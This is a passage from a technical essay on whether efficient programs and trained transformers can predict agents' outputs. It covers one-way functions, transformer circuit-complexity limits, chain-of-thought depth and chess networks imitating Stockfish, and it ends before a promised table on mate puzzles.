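Impagliazzo and Levin also claimed the converse, that if one-way functions don't exist, a fast program can predict nearly any sequence that a fast program generates. They left the proof details to a later paper. Hirahara and Nanashima gave full proofs in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023).

Suppose a source is a polynomial-time program that tosses coins and writes a sequence of symbols. We have its code and have seen the first i symbols, and we want to predict the next one. If one-way functions don't exist, we can do it as follows:

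1. Consider the function that takes the source's coin tosses and returns the first i symbols. It is computable in polynomial time because the source is.
2. This function isn't one-way, so a fast program can work backwards from the symbols we have seen to tosses that would produce them. A stronger version of this step lets us draw a random sample from all the tosses that fit, with each almost equally likely.
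3. Run the source on the sampled tosses and read off symbol i + 1.

The real tosses were random, so given the symbols we have seen, each set of tosses that fits them is equally likely to be the real one. The sample in step 2 therefore has almost the same distribution as the real tosses, and the symbol in step 3 has almost the same distribution as the real next symbol. If we repeat the procedure 1,000 times and 700 of the runs produce a 1, we forecast a probability of about 70% that the real next symbol is 1.

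For example, suppose the source tosses three coins and writes two symbols. The first is 1 if coin A or coin B is heads, and the second is 1 if coins B and C are both heads. If the first symbol is 1, six of the eight possible results remain, and B and C are both heads in two of them. The right forecast for a second 1 is therefore 1/3.

To predict the next symbol, we need to choose at random among all the sets of tosses that fit. A program that always returned three heads would correctly answer the question "which tosses could have produced this symbol?", but we would then predict a second 1 with certainty. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that if no function is one-way, we can make this random choice. One way is to put random odd-or-even constraints on the coins, like those that Valiant and Vazirani put on the variables of a formula. If we add so many constraints that most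 attempts leave no set of tosses and the rest usually leave just one, each set that fits the symbols is about equally likely to be the one we find.

A predictor that samples from the correct probabilities can guess less accurately than one that always picks the most likely symbol. Hirahara and Nanashima give the example of a bit that is 1 two-thirds of the time. Guessing by drawing one sample is right with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, while always guessing 1 is right with probability 2/3. To get the best guess, we have to draw many samples and choose the most common symbol.

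### Predicting a source without its code

The procedure above uses the source's code, but Hirahara and Nanashima showed that we can avoid this by replacing the source with a universal program, which reads its first random bits as instructions and runs them for a limited number of steps. If the real source has a description of d bits, the universal program has a 1/2ᵈ chance of starting with that description. It therefore produces every text with at least 1/2ᵈ times the real source's probability, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

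Forecasters can measure their error by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. By this measure, someone who predicts with the universal program loses at most about d bits more over the whole text than someone who knows the source. If the source has a description of d = 1,000 bits and the text has 100,000 symbols, the average extra loss is at most about 0.01 bits per symbol. So predictions may be poor at first, but for most of a long text they are nearly as good as if we had the code.

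The same method would let an eavesdropper impersonate people. Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages while Eve listens. If one-way functions don't exist, Eve can eventually produce messages that Alice can't reliably tell from Bob's, even if Alice and Bob change their behaviour as they go. The number of messages Eve needs to hear is proportional to the length of the secret.

All this assumes that the source produces its text in polynomial time. We also need a limit on that time, because the predictor's running time grows with it. A table of optimal chess moves that took a century of computing to produce is outside the guarantee, unless we use at least a comparable amount of computing to predict it. A list of products and their prime factors is covered, because the source only had to multiply the primes. Any secrets that the source starts with must also come from an efficient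 random process.

The predictor runs in polynomial time, but it may be far too slow to use. Without prior knowledge of the source, its running time can grow exponentially with how hard it is to produce the source's description quickly. This exponential term is constant for any fixed source, but Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that it could be huge.

### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo described in 1995 five worlds that we might live in, depending on how the open questions in complexity theory turn out. They differ in what a predictor can do:

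| World | What is true there | Predicting efficient sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so | Possible |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but only on rare instances | Possible in typical cases |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on typical instances, but one-way functions don't exist | Possible in typical cases |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key ciphers don't | Impossible for some sources |
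| Cryptomania | Public-key ciphers exist | Impossible for some sources |

Cryptographers mostly assume that we live in Cryptomania, and online card payments rely on the same assumption. But nobody has ruled out the alternatives. Nanashima's *Learning Theory in Heuristica and Pessiland* describes both worlds in its title as consistent with current knowledge.

Hard problems alone don't make an agent's output unpredictable, and Pessiland is an example. In Pessiland, typical formulas can be hard to solve, but nobody can quickly produce a hard formula together with its solution. If they could, the function that turns their random choices into the formula would be one-way. Impagliazzo and Levin describe this as the difference between problems that are hard for someone else and problems that are hard for oneself. People in Pessiland can come up with puzzles that are hard for everyone, including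 themselves. Yudkowsky's examples require puzzles that are hard only for the reader, so they work only in Minicrypt and Cryptomania.

Pessiland got its name because its inhabitants would have neither fast methods for typical NP problems nor secure ciphers. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling it "Learnabilica" because so many kinds of learning would be easy there.

### What precomputed tables can do

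A predictor who expects to see many hashes can do some of the work in advance. Suppose the plaintexts are random strings of 40 bits, so there are about 1.1 trillion of them. A complete list of plaintexts, sorted by their hashes, would take about 5.5 terabytes. Martin Hellman published a method in 1980 that needs much less storage in exchange for some computation at the time of each lookup:

1. Start with any plaintext and hash it. Turn the hash into a new 40-bit plaintext by a fixed rule, such as keeping its first 40 bits. Repeat this about 10,000 times, and store only the first and last plaintexts of the chain.
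2. Build many chains in this way from different starting points.
3. To invert a new hash, apply the rule and continue the chain from there until it reaches a stored last plaintext.
4. Go back to the start of that chain and recompute it. The plaintext that comes just before the hash is the answer.

Chains that use the same rule often merge and then cover the same plaintexts. Hellman therefore divided them into many tables, each with its own rule. For 40-bit plaintexts, about 10,000 tables with 10,000 chains each take up roughly a gigabyte. A lookup takes about 100 million hashes and succeeds slightly more than half the time, whereas trying plaintexts one by one takes about 550 billion hashes on average.

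Building the tables still takes about a trillion hashes, so they are worthwhile only for someone who wants to invert many hashes of the same function. A writer can defeat them by adding a random string, called a salt, to each plaintext before hashing it. The writer publishes the salt beside the hash, but the predictor would need new tables for every salt. The tables are also impractical for random 128-bit plaintexts, because building them would take more than 10³⁸ hashes.

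### What training would reward

Training a neural network is also computation done in advance, so a language model could in principle learn to invert some hashes. Whether it would depends on how much that would reduce its training loss, which is the same logarithmic measure of error as above. The loss is 3 bits if the model gives the actual next piece of text a probability of 1/8, and 10 bits if it gives a probability of 1/1,024.

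Suppose the text is a hash followed by a random 40-bit plaintext. A model that knows nothing about the plaintext gives each possibility a probability of 1/2⁴⁰, for a loss of 40 bits. Now suppose it could try 2³⁰ plaintexts, or about a billion, before answering:

1. With probability 2³⁰/2⁴⁰, or 1/1,024, it finds the plaintext, and its loss is close to zero.
2. Otherwise it can rule out the plaintexts it has tried, which reduces the loss from 40 bits to about 39.9986.
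3. The expected loss is therefore about 39.96 bits.

Computing a billion hashes reduces a model's loss by only 0.04 bits out of 40. The reduction is proportional to the share of plaintexts tried, so the model would have to try hundreds of billions of them to halve its loss.

Ordinary knowledge about plaintexts is far more useful, because people's choices are predictable. Suppose half of the plaintexts come from a list of 1,000 common passwords and the rest are random. A model that knows the list but computes no hashes has an expected loss of about 26 bits. If it also hashes the 1,000 passwords and compares the results with the given hash, its expected loss falls to about 20 bits.

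Paul Christiano made a related point in reply to Yudkowsky. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Playing perfectly requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense it is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a trained policy can win a third of the time by ignoring the encrypted move and playing at random, so if we see that win rate, we learn nothing interesting from the difficulty of perfect play.

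The cipher must include random padding. Otherwise a player with the public key could encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" and see which result matches. With good padding, a player can improve only by studying the opponent. If the opponent plays rock 40% of the time, a policy that always plays paper wins 40% of its games.

Christiano's reply is consistent with the claim that human ability is not a ceiling for predicting text. He points out that we can learn little about a model that is far from perfect from how hard perfect prediction is. The relevant improvements for such a model are the easiest ones, and breaking ciphers is among the hardest.

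### Transformers trained on pseudorandom numbers

Researchers have tested what networks learn from sequences designed to look random. A linear congruential generator, one of the simplest sources of such sequences, multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8, starting from 0, it produces 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1 and then repeats.

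Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next number in such sequences, then tested them on values of a and c that had not appeared in training. When the modulus was always the same, the networks predicted sequences with moduli up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion). When the modulus was also new, they succeeded up to 2¹⁶ (65,536), but only with at least three layers.

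For a fixed modulus, Tao and colleagues worked out how the networks do it. If m is a power of two, the last binary digit of the numbers repeats every two steps, the second-last every four steps, and so on. In the example above, the numbers four steps apart are 0 and 4 (000 and 100 in binary), 3 and 7 (011 and 111), 2 and 6 (010 and 110), and 5 and 1 (101 and 001). Each pair has the same last two digits. A network can therefore copy two digits from the number four steps back, or three from the number eight steps back. Consistent with this, accuracy rose in jumps at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and later power-of-two positions in the sequence.

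The networks found a real pattern, but their method needs far more data than algebra does. Someone who knows that the modulus is 8 can find the rule from the first three numbers. The differences between them are 3 and −1. Multiplying the first difference by a must give the second modulo 8, so 3a must leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. Only a = 5 does this, which makes c = 3. So a network's performance can be a poor guide to how hard a sequence is to predict.

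Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on permuted congruential generators, which are harder to predict. These generators run a linear congruential generator internally, but scramble each number and reveal only part of it. NumPy, a widely used numerical computing library, uses one by default. The transformers learned to predict these generators for moduli up to 2²², or about 4.2 million, again with unseen values of a and c. According to Tao and Barkeshli, published attacks on these generators assume that the attacker knows a and m.

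The networks could still predict the output when most of it was hidden. In one experiment, a linear congruential generator with a modulus of 2¹⁶ revealed only one bit of each number. After seeing about 256 bits, a network predicted the next one with 95% accuracy.

Larger moduli were a more serious obstacle. To reach 90% accuracy on permuted generators with modulus m, a network had to see about √m/2 numbers from the sequence, which is 128 for a modulus of 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²². This requirement grows exponentially with the size of the generator's internal state, doubling with every two bits added. With moduli of 2²⁰ or more, networks also made almost no progress within the training budget unless they started from a network trained on a smaller modulus and saw some sequences from that modulus early in training.

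NumPy's generator has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the same relationship held, a network would need to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers, which would take almost 300 years to generate at a billion numbers per second. This is a long extrapolation from small generators, and a different method might need much less data, since permuted congruential generators aren't designed to be secure against attackers. The experiments therefore don't show whether networks could predict a cipher's output, but the amount of data networks need already grows exponentially on easier sequences.

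Producing pseudorandom numbers is much easier for a transformer than predicting the output of an unknown generator. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can carry out the steps of two common generators, the linear congruential generator (with a single layer) and the Mersenne Twister. But this transformer starts with the generator's constants and internal state, just as Yudkowsky's writer starts with the two primes.

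## What a trained network can compute in one pass

A routing program can work on a tour for hours, but a language model predicts each next piece of a text in one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. Its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, may have taken months of computing to train. How well it can predict an agent therefore depends on how much useful information the weights hold and on how many steps in a row the layers can carry out.

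Some problems need a lot of computation but few sequential steps. A circuit can check whether a formula with ten variables has a solution by testing all 1,024 assignments in parallel, finishing within a few dozen steps. Each extra variable doubles the number of tests but adds only a few steps. Local search, by contrast, may take millions of improvements, each of which needs little computation but starts from the result of the one before.

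### What training can store

In complexity theory, advice is information that a program receives before it sees the instance. Advice may depend on the size of the instance but must be the same for all instances of that size, and the time taken to compute it does not count. For example, the fifth Busy Beaver value, which took decades to establish, is advice for deciding whether a five-state machine halts. Hellman's tables for inverting hashes are also advice.

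P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of advice. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it equivalently as the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a different circuit allowed for each input length. A network's weights are a kind of advice, so we can ask whether enough training could make a network of reasonable size solve SAT.

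The advice cannot store the answer for every formula. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 million possible three-variable clauses, and a formula can contain any selection of them, so there are about 2 to the power of 1.3 million formulas. The advice would have to compress the list of answers enormously.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton gave a reason in 1980 to think that it can't. Consider the earlier formula, (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), as a game in which an opponent chooses x and we then choose y and z. We can always satisfy the formula by making y the opposite of x and z the same as x. This rule covers every move the opponent can make. If small circuits could solve SAT, there would be a short rule of this kind for every such game that we can win:

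1. Yes-or-no answers about formulas are enough to find a solution, so if polynomial-size circuits solve SAT, other polynomial-size circuits find solutions.
2. Suppose that, whatever the opponent chooses, we can complete a solution. One of these circuits then finds our reply to every choice.
3. "Do we have a reply to every choice?" is therefore the same question as "Is there one small circuit whose replies work against every choice?" We don't need to trust the circuit, because we can check its replies in the formula.

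We could use the same exchange to shorten questions about games with any fixed number of alternating moves, until only two moves were left. These questions make up the polynomial hierarchy, which would therefore collapse to its second level if NP were contained in P/poly (the Karp–Lipton theorem). Most researchers doubt that the hierarchy collapses, because even if every move has a good reply, it doesn't seem to follow that a short rulebook can list the replies.

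The theorem applies no matter how long training runs, but it only describes how a network's size must grow as formulas get longer if the network is to be right on every formula. It leaves open whether a network of practical size could be right on most of the formulas people ask about.

### How many steps the layers allow

A transformer represents each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, as a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms each list separately. A computer can process all the tokens at once, but it has to finish each layer before starting the next.

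Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰, assuming that the numbers inside the network have at most a constant multiple of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which test whether at least, or at most, a given number of their inputs are 1. "Uniform" means that a simple program can write out the circuit for each input length, so the circuits can't have arbitrary information built in for each length.

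The limit doesn't depend much on the assumption about precision. Li and colleagues show that if precision stays fixed as the input grows, as it does in practice, the network is confined to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits can't count how many of their inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to precision far higher than anything practical.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallelism makes training on a massive scale possible, so they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

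### Problems that seem to need many steps in a row

In the circuit value problem, we are given a circuit of logic gates and its input values and must work out its output. Suppose the inputs are p = 1 and q = 0, and the gates are

- a = p and q;
- b = not a;
- c = b and p;
- d = not c.

We find a = 0, then b = 1, then c = 1, then d = 0. Each gate needs the value of the one before it, so extra helpers don't speed us up. A chain of 1,000 gates takes 1,000 rounds with this method.

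A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P reduces to it by a very simple rewriting. The circuit value problem is P-complete because we can unroll the run of any polynomial-time program into a circuit, with one block of gates per step. A shallow method for evaluating all circuits would therefore give a shallow method for every problem in P. Researchers generally believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

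A Horn formula can contain rules such as "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". These two merge into "if A, then C", and merging neighboring rules in pairs shortens a chain of 1,024 rules to one in ten rounds. The difficulty starts with rules that have more than one condition, such as "if A and B, then C", which don't merge so simply. Deciding whether a Horn formula has a solution is P-complete, and Merrill and Sabharwal list it among the problems that transformers can't solve perfectly in one pass, assuming that uniform TC⁰ and P are different.

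Some outcomes that follow from a goal are therefore easy for an ordinary program to predict but probably impossible to predict in a single forward pass. Planning in a Markov decision process, such as deciding when to repair a machine, is also P-complete. For this reason, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, expect that a network of limited depth will struggle to do much planning in one pass. These results hold only for large enough inputs, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. A particular network may solve every small instance, including all those its users care about.

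### Writing down intermediate steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't cover a network that reads its own earlier output, as a language model does when it writes a chain of thought. The model produces one token per pass, then runs again on the longer text. In the circuit above, it could write the value of a, then use that to write the value of b, and so on. Li and colleagues proved that with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that circuits with T gates can solve. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve every problem in P/poly, which includes P.

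Li and colleagues show that if the number of chain-of-thought steps grows only like log n, a network with fixed precision still can't compute anything outside AC⁰. Under different assumptions about precision, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a network can't solve P-complete problems with a logarithmic chain, while a chain as long as the input lets it compute substantially more.

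Li and colleagues tested this by training transformers on large amounts of artificial data for four tasks, which were adding numbers and keeping the remainder, composing permutations, repeated squaring, and the circuit value problem. The addition task is easy to do in parallel, and its simplest version, deciding whether a sum is odd or even, needs only one layer. Repeated squaring is the operation from the RSA example, and nobody knows how to skip ahead in general without factoring the modulus. On the three tasks other than addition, networks that had to answer at once either needed very many layers or failed. Networks trained to write their intermediate steps succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers.

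Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how many sequential steps a model can carry out between one readable token and the next, which they call its opaque serial depth. They break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs and count the longest path through them. Adding 1,000 numbers counts as ten steps, because we can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. For Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, the count is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps. These figures are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest one is probably intractable.

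*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that a standard transformer's opaque serial depth is proportional to its number of layers. Other designs allow much more. A recurrent network's depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text, because the network passes information internally from each token to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text instead of writing it token by token. The upper bound on this model's opaque serial depth is 608,016 steps if people can't read the intermediate versions and 23,571 if they can, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding standard model, Gemma 4 26B A4B.

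These numbers don't measure how long a task a model can finish without writing anything. A network might use only a small part of its depth, or it might recognize a pattern and solve a problem that would take a person thousands of steps. Researchers have to test that ability separately, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes its measure as a complement to such tests.

### When many steps collapse into a few

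Suppose a program tracks a lamp through a long list of instructions, each of which is "switch on", "switch off" or "toggle". It could follow the list from the beginning, but it is quicker to find the last "switch on" or "switch off" and check whether the number of toggles after it is odd or even. The lamp is a finite automaton with two states.

Shortcuts exist for other automata too. Suppose you shuffle five cups 1,024 times. Any two successive shuffles have the same effect as some single shuffle, so combining them in pairs reduces 1,024 shuffles to 512, then 256, and finally to one after ten rounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that such shortcuts are very common and that for some automata the number of layers needed doesn't grow with the length of the input. Transformers also learned the shortcuts through ordinary training. For the five cups, researchers widely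 conjecture that no method in TC⁰ works. If that's true, the number of layers has to grow with the number of shuffles, though only slowly.

A predictor can therefore skip most of an agent's steps if those steps combine in a simple way. The Collatz sequence is a harder test. It halves a number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3, adds 1 and halves the result. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained transformers to compute what they call the long Collatz step. Starting from an odd number, this step applies the rule for odd numbers until it reaches an even number, then halves until it reaches an odd one. For example, 7 goes to 11, 17 and 26, which halves to the answer, 13.

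If the first loop runs k times and the second k′ times, the answer is ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1)/2ᵏ′. For 7, with k = 3 and k′ = 1, this gives (27 − 1)/2 = 13. Given k and k′, a network can use the formula instead of running the loops. Both values depend only on the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n. The value of k is the number of 1s at the end, so it is 3 for 7, which is 111 in binary.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random examples with odd numbers up to 10¹². The networks wrote out the digits of the answer but no intermediate numbers. Their accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. A base divisible by a high power of two helps because a number's last binary digits then depend only on its last few digits in that base.

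All the networks learned in the same order, one pair of loop lengths at a time. They began with k = k′ = 1, which covers a quarter of odd numbers, so accuracy first settled at 25%. Adding the pair k = 2, k′ = 1 raised it to about 37%, and two more pairs raised it to about 55%. At each stage, the networks were almost always right on the pairs they had learned and almost always wrong on the others.

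Charton and Narayanan estimate that in over 90% of failures, the networks did the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths. For 5, the correct sequence is 8, 4, 2, 1, so k = 1 and k′ = 3. A network that had learned only k′ = 1 for this k would halve once and answer 4 instead of 1. In odd bases, about 70% of the errors were the right answer multiplied by a power of two in this way.

Long loops are rare among random numbers, so Charton and Narayanan trained networks on more examples with a large k. The networks using odd bases learned almost nothing, and most of the others did no better or somewhat worse. Training networks to predict only k and k′ didn't help either. Those using odd bases always predicted 1 and 1, which is right 25% of the time, although many odd-base networks had exceeded 70% when trained to predict the full answer.

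If an agent's program contains loops, a one-pass predictor may learn to predict the results of short runs directly and treat a longer run as if it had stopped early, without learning a method that works for runs of every length.

### Training networks to find paths

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on a search problem. Each example lists the one-way links of a graph without loops in random order, along with a start and a goal. The transformer must name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. If two links leave the start and only one leads to the goal, the transformer has to look ahead far enough to determine which one.

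Accuracy depended heavily on the training examples. In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a six-layer transformer trained on 883 million such examples had low accuracy when it had to look further ahead, for example five steps. Saparov and colleagues therefore constructed balanced examples in which all distances were equally common and simple tricks didn't work. A transformer trained on these was nearly perfect on every kind of test. One trained on distances of up to 12 steps also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

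They then examined how the trained transformers handled 2,000 new examples by changing parts of the input and of the attention and recording how the output changed. Almost all of the examples were explained by a method in which the transformer stores, for every node, a set of nodes reachable from it, and merges these sets from layer to layer. If node 3 is reachable from node 1 and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can record that node 5 is reachable from node 1. As with merging the one-premise Horn rules in pairs, the distance covered can double with each layer. The transformers often merged smaller sets than they could have, since they had more layers than the training examples required.

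*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports theoretical work suggesting that a logarithmic number of layers is necessary and sufficient for problems like graph connectivity. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide which nodes are connected if no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. For four layers, the limit is 81 steps.

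Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on networks of nodes with different maximum sizes, using 14 random starting points for each size and 236 million examples for each run. The share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum number of nodes grew. At 31 nodes, transformers with more weights didn't reliably need less training. Eight doublings can cover 256 steps, far more than paths among a few dozen nodes require, so the training failed even though the transformers had enough layers in principle.

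Ye and colleagues found that training can fail when it includes examples beyond the 3ᴸ limit. Those examples push the transformer towards a crude rule based on how many links each node has, while examples within the limit push it towards the exact method. When the team kept the training examples within the limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact method. This probably doesn't explain the failures that Saparov and colleagues saw, because the paths in that work were short.

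Writing out the steps helped less than the theory might suggest. Saparov and colleagues also trained transformers to continue a written-out search, including backtracking from dead ends. Three layers were enough for every size they tried, but the task still became harder to learn as the number of nodes grew, and larger transformers didn't solve this. A chain of thought gives a network more steps, but training still has to teach it which step to take each time.

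### Language models on small 3-SAT formulas

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato et al., 2025) tested large language models on about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas and let the models write out their reasoning. The formulas had one to ten variables and up to 11 clauses per variable, including the hard region near 4.27. In one version of the test, each clause represented a diner's preferences. Someone who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie is satisfied if the group's order includes nachos, includes ratatouille or leaves out pie. The model had to find an order that satisfied everyone or report that none existed.

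GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on the easy formulas, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. They also did better when more of the possible assignments were solutions, as we would expect if they were partly guessing. DeepSeek R1, trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, was more accurate in the hard region than the others were in the easy regions. Its accuracy didn't depend on how many solutions a formula had.

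R1 wrote longer reasoning for longer formulas and for those in the hard region, while the other models wrote about the same amount whatever the formula. Hazra and colleagues read R1's reasoning on some formulas and found that it resembled a SAT solver's search, including backtracking after a contradiction. GPT-4o chose values one after another and didn't backtrack.

R1 also made mistakes that a solver wouldn't. It sometimes stopped before trying every branch, overlooked one of 48 clauses, or kept using a value it had already withdrawn. It accurately recognized formulas with solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, but it often failed to find the solutions themselves. Its search was less orderly when the formula came as a restaurant order instead of a list of clauses.

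The hardness of SAT can't explain these failures, because a formula with ten variables has at most 1,024 assignments, which an ordinary program can check almost instantly. The models also had room to write out a search, so the test measured whether they had learned to do this reliably. R1's results suggest that training on long reasoning helps. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores don't set a limit for later models.

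## Predicting a chess engine's move without its search

Chess is far better than small 3-SAT formulas for measuring how well a trained network can replace an agent's search. Researchers can use Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero, two open-source programs that play better than any person, to label millions of positions with the moves the engine chooses. They can then count how often a network picks the same move without searching. We can't infer this rate for the ordinary board from the theorems about n × n chess.

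Both programs search possible continuations and evaluate the resulting positions. Leela, like DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero, guides this search with a neural network that outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The search mostly explores moves that have a high probability or have led to good positions so far, and the engine plays the move it has explored most often.

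The policy therefore already predicts the search. Suppose that in one position of a training game the search tries a knight move 450 times, a pawn move 120 times and all other moves 30 times in total. Training then pushes the policy towards 75% for the knight move, 20% for the pawn move and 5% for the rest. If the policy predicted the search perfectly, the search would be unnecessary.

### Copying Stockfish

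In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions, and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to score each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They converted the scores from hundredths of a pawn to chances of winning, so a one-pawn advantage becomes 59% and a three-pawn advantage becomes 75%.

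They compared three things that a network could learn to predict:

- **Action-values.** The network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the winning chance that Stockfish gives the move. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for every legal move and takes the highest result.
- **State-values.** The network receives only a position and predicts the winning chance of the player to move. To choose, a program tries every legal move and takes the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest chance.
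- **Behavioural cloning.** The network receives a position and directly predicts the move that Stockfish scores highest, in a single run.

The largest network had 270 million parameters, but they made this comparison with networks of 9 million parameters and the data from one million games:

| Prediction target | Training examples | Same move as Stockfish | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
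| Action-values | 1.6 billion | 63.0% | 83.3% |
| State-values | 55 million | 58.5% | 77.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | 55 million | 56.7% | 65.7% |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so random guessing would match Stockfish about 3% of the time. The action-value network did best, mainly because it had about 30 times as many training examples. When each network had 40 million examples, the action-value and state-value networks played equally well. The behavioural-cloning network still did worse, probably because its labels don't include how good the other moves are.

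Not all of the remaining 37% are mistakes. When several moves tie for the best score, the labelling program picks one arbitrarily, so even perfect scores wouldn't always identify its choice. Mismatches would still add up over a whole game. If each prediction succeeded independently 63% of the time, the chance of getting 40 moves in a row right would be about 1 in 100 million.

The largest network took 57 milliseconds on a specialized chip to choose a move, while the labelling procedure took about 1.5 seconds per position. As with Hellman's tables for inverting hashes, most of the computation happens in advance. If only labelling time is counted as upfront work, copying Stockfish saves time only when predicting moves for more than about 500 million positions.

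### Ratings with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues then played the networks and engines against each other and calculated Elo ratings. The largest transformer reached 2299, and the version of Stockfish that labelled its data reached 2711. With that 412-point gap, the network would be expected to score fewer than 9 points in 100 games against the engine it imitates, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

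AlphaZero and Leela allow a cleaner comparison, because the same network can play with or without its search. The table gives the rating and, in brackets, the share of 10,000 puzzles solved:

| Engine | Policy's first choice | Value of every legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

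Search adds 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. But Leela's policy alone is 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, so better training can provide much of the strength an older engine gained from search.

The middle column already involves some search, because scoring the position after every legal move means looking one move ahead. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe this as emulating a search of depth 1 and estimate that it takes about 20 times as much computation as running the policy once. Their network, with about 240 million parameters, reached 2347 with its policy and 2385 when it scored every legal move. That 38-point gain is much smaller than AlphaZero's 215 or Leela's 126. Looking one move ahead may help less as the policy improves, but the three networks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

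The 270-million-parameter transformer also depends on comparing every legal move, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as playing without explicit search. It receives the move but not the resulting position, so its layers must compute the move's effect. In clearly won positions, the network sometimes switched between different ways of winning and never finished the game. So when its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated them as winning, the program running the network played the one Stockfish rated highest.

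### Playing strength and agreement with Stockfish

In fast games on Lichess, the largest transformer earned a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- People tend to resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape when the network fails to finish the game.
- Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups' ratings aren't on quite the same scale.
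- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do.

The results against strong human opponents therefore make the network look like a closer copy of Stockfish than it is. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of at least National Master level to study the network's games, and the players found that its style differed from Stockfish's. It often gave up pieces for long-term pressure, including in positions where Stockfish evaluated this as a mistake. In one game it strongly favored giving up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated it as worse. One move later, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's.

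A network can also disagree with an engine because the engine is wrong. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break through. Their network gave a 76% chance of a draw and put 93% of its probability on the only move that held the position. Stockfish, after searching 11 billion positions, rated its own side as seven pawns ahead, and its estimate stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. The network's greater accuracy would have made it a worse predictor of Stockfish's evaluation.

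### Longer mates

A newer Leela network, BT4, shows how accuracy changes as the winning line gets longer. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested its policy on Lichess puzzles where the player can force checkmate. They used 20,000 positions for each length up to four moves and 5,000 for mates in five:

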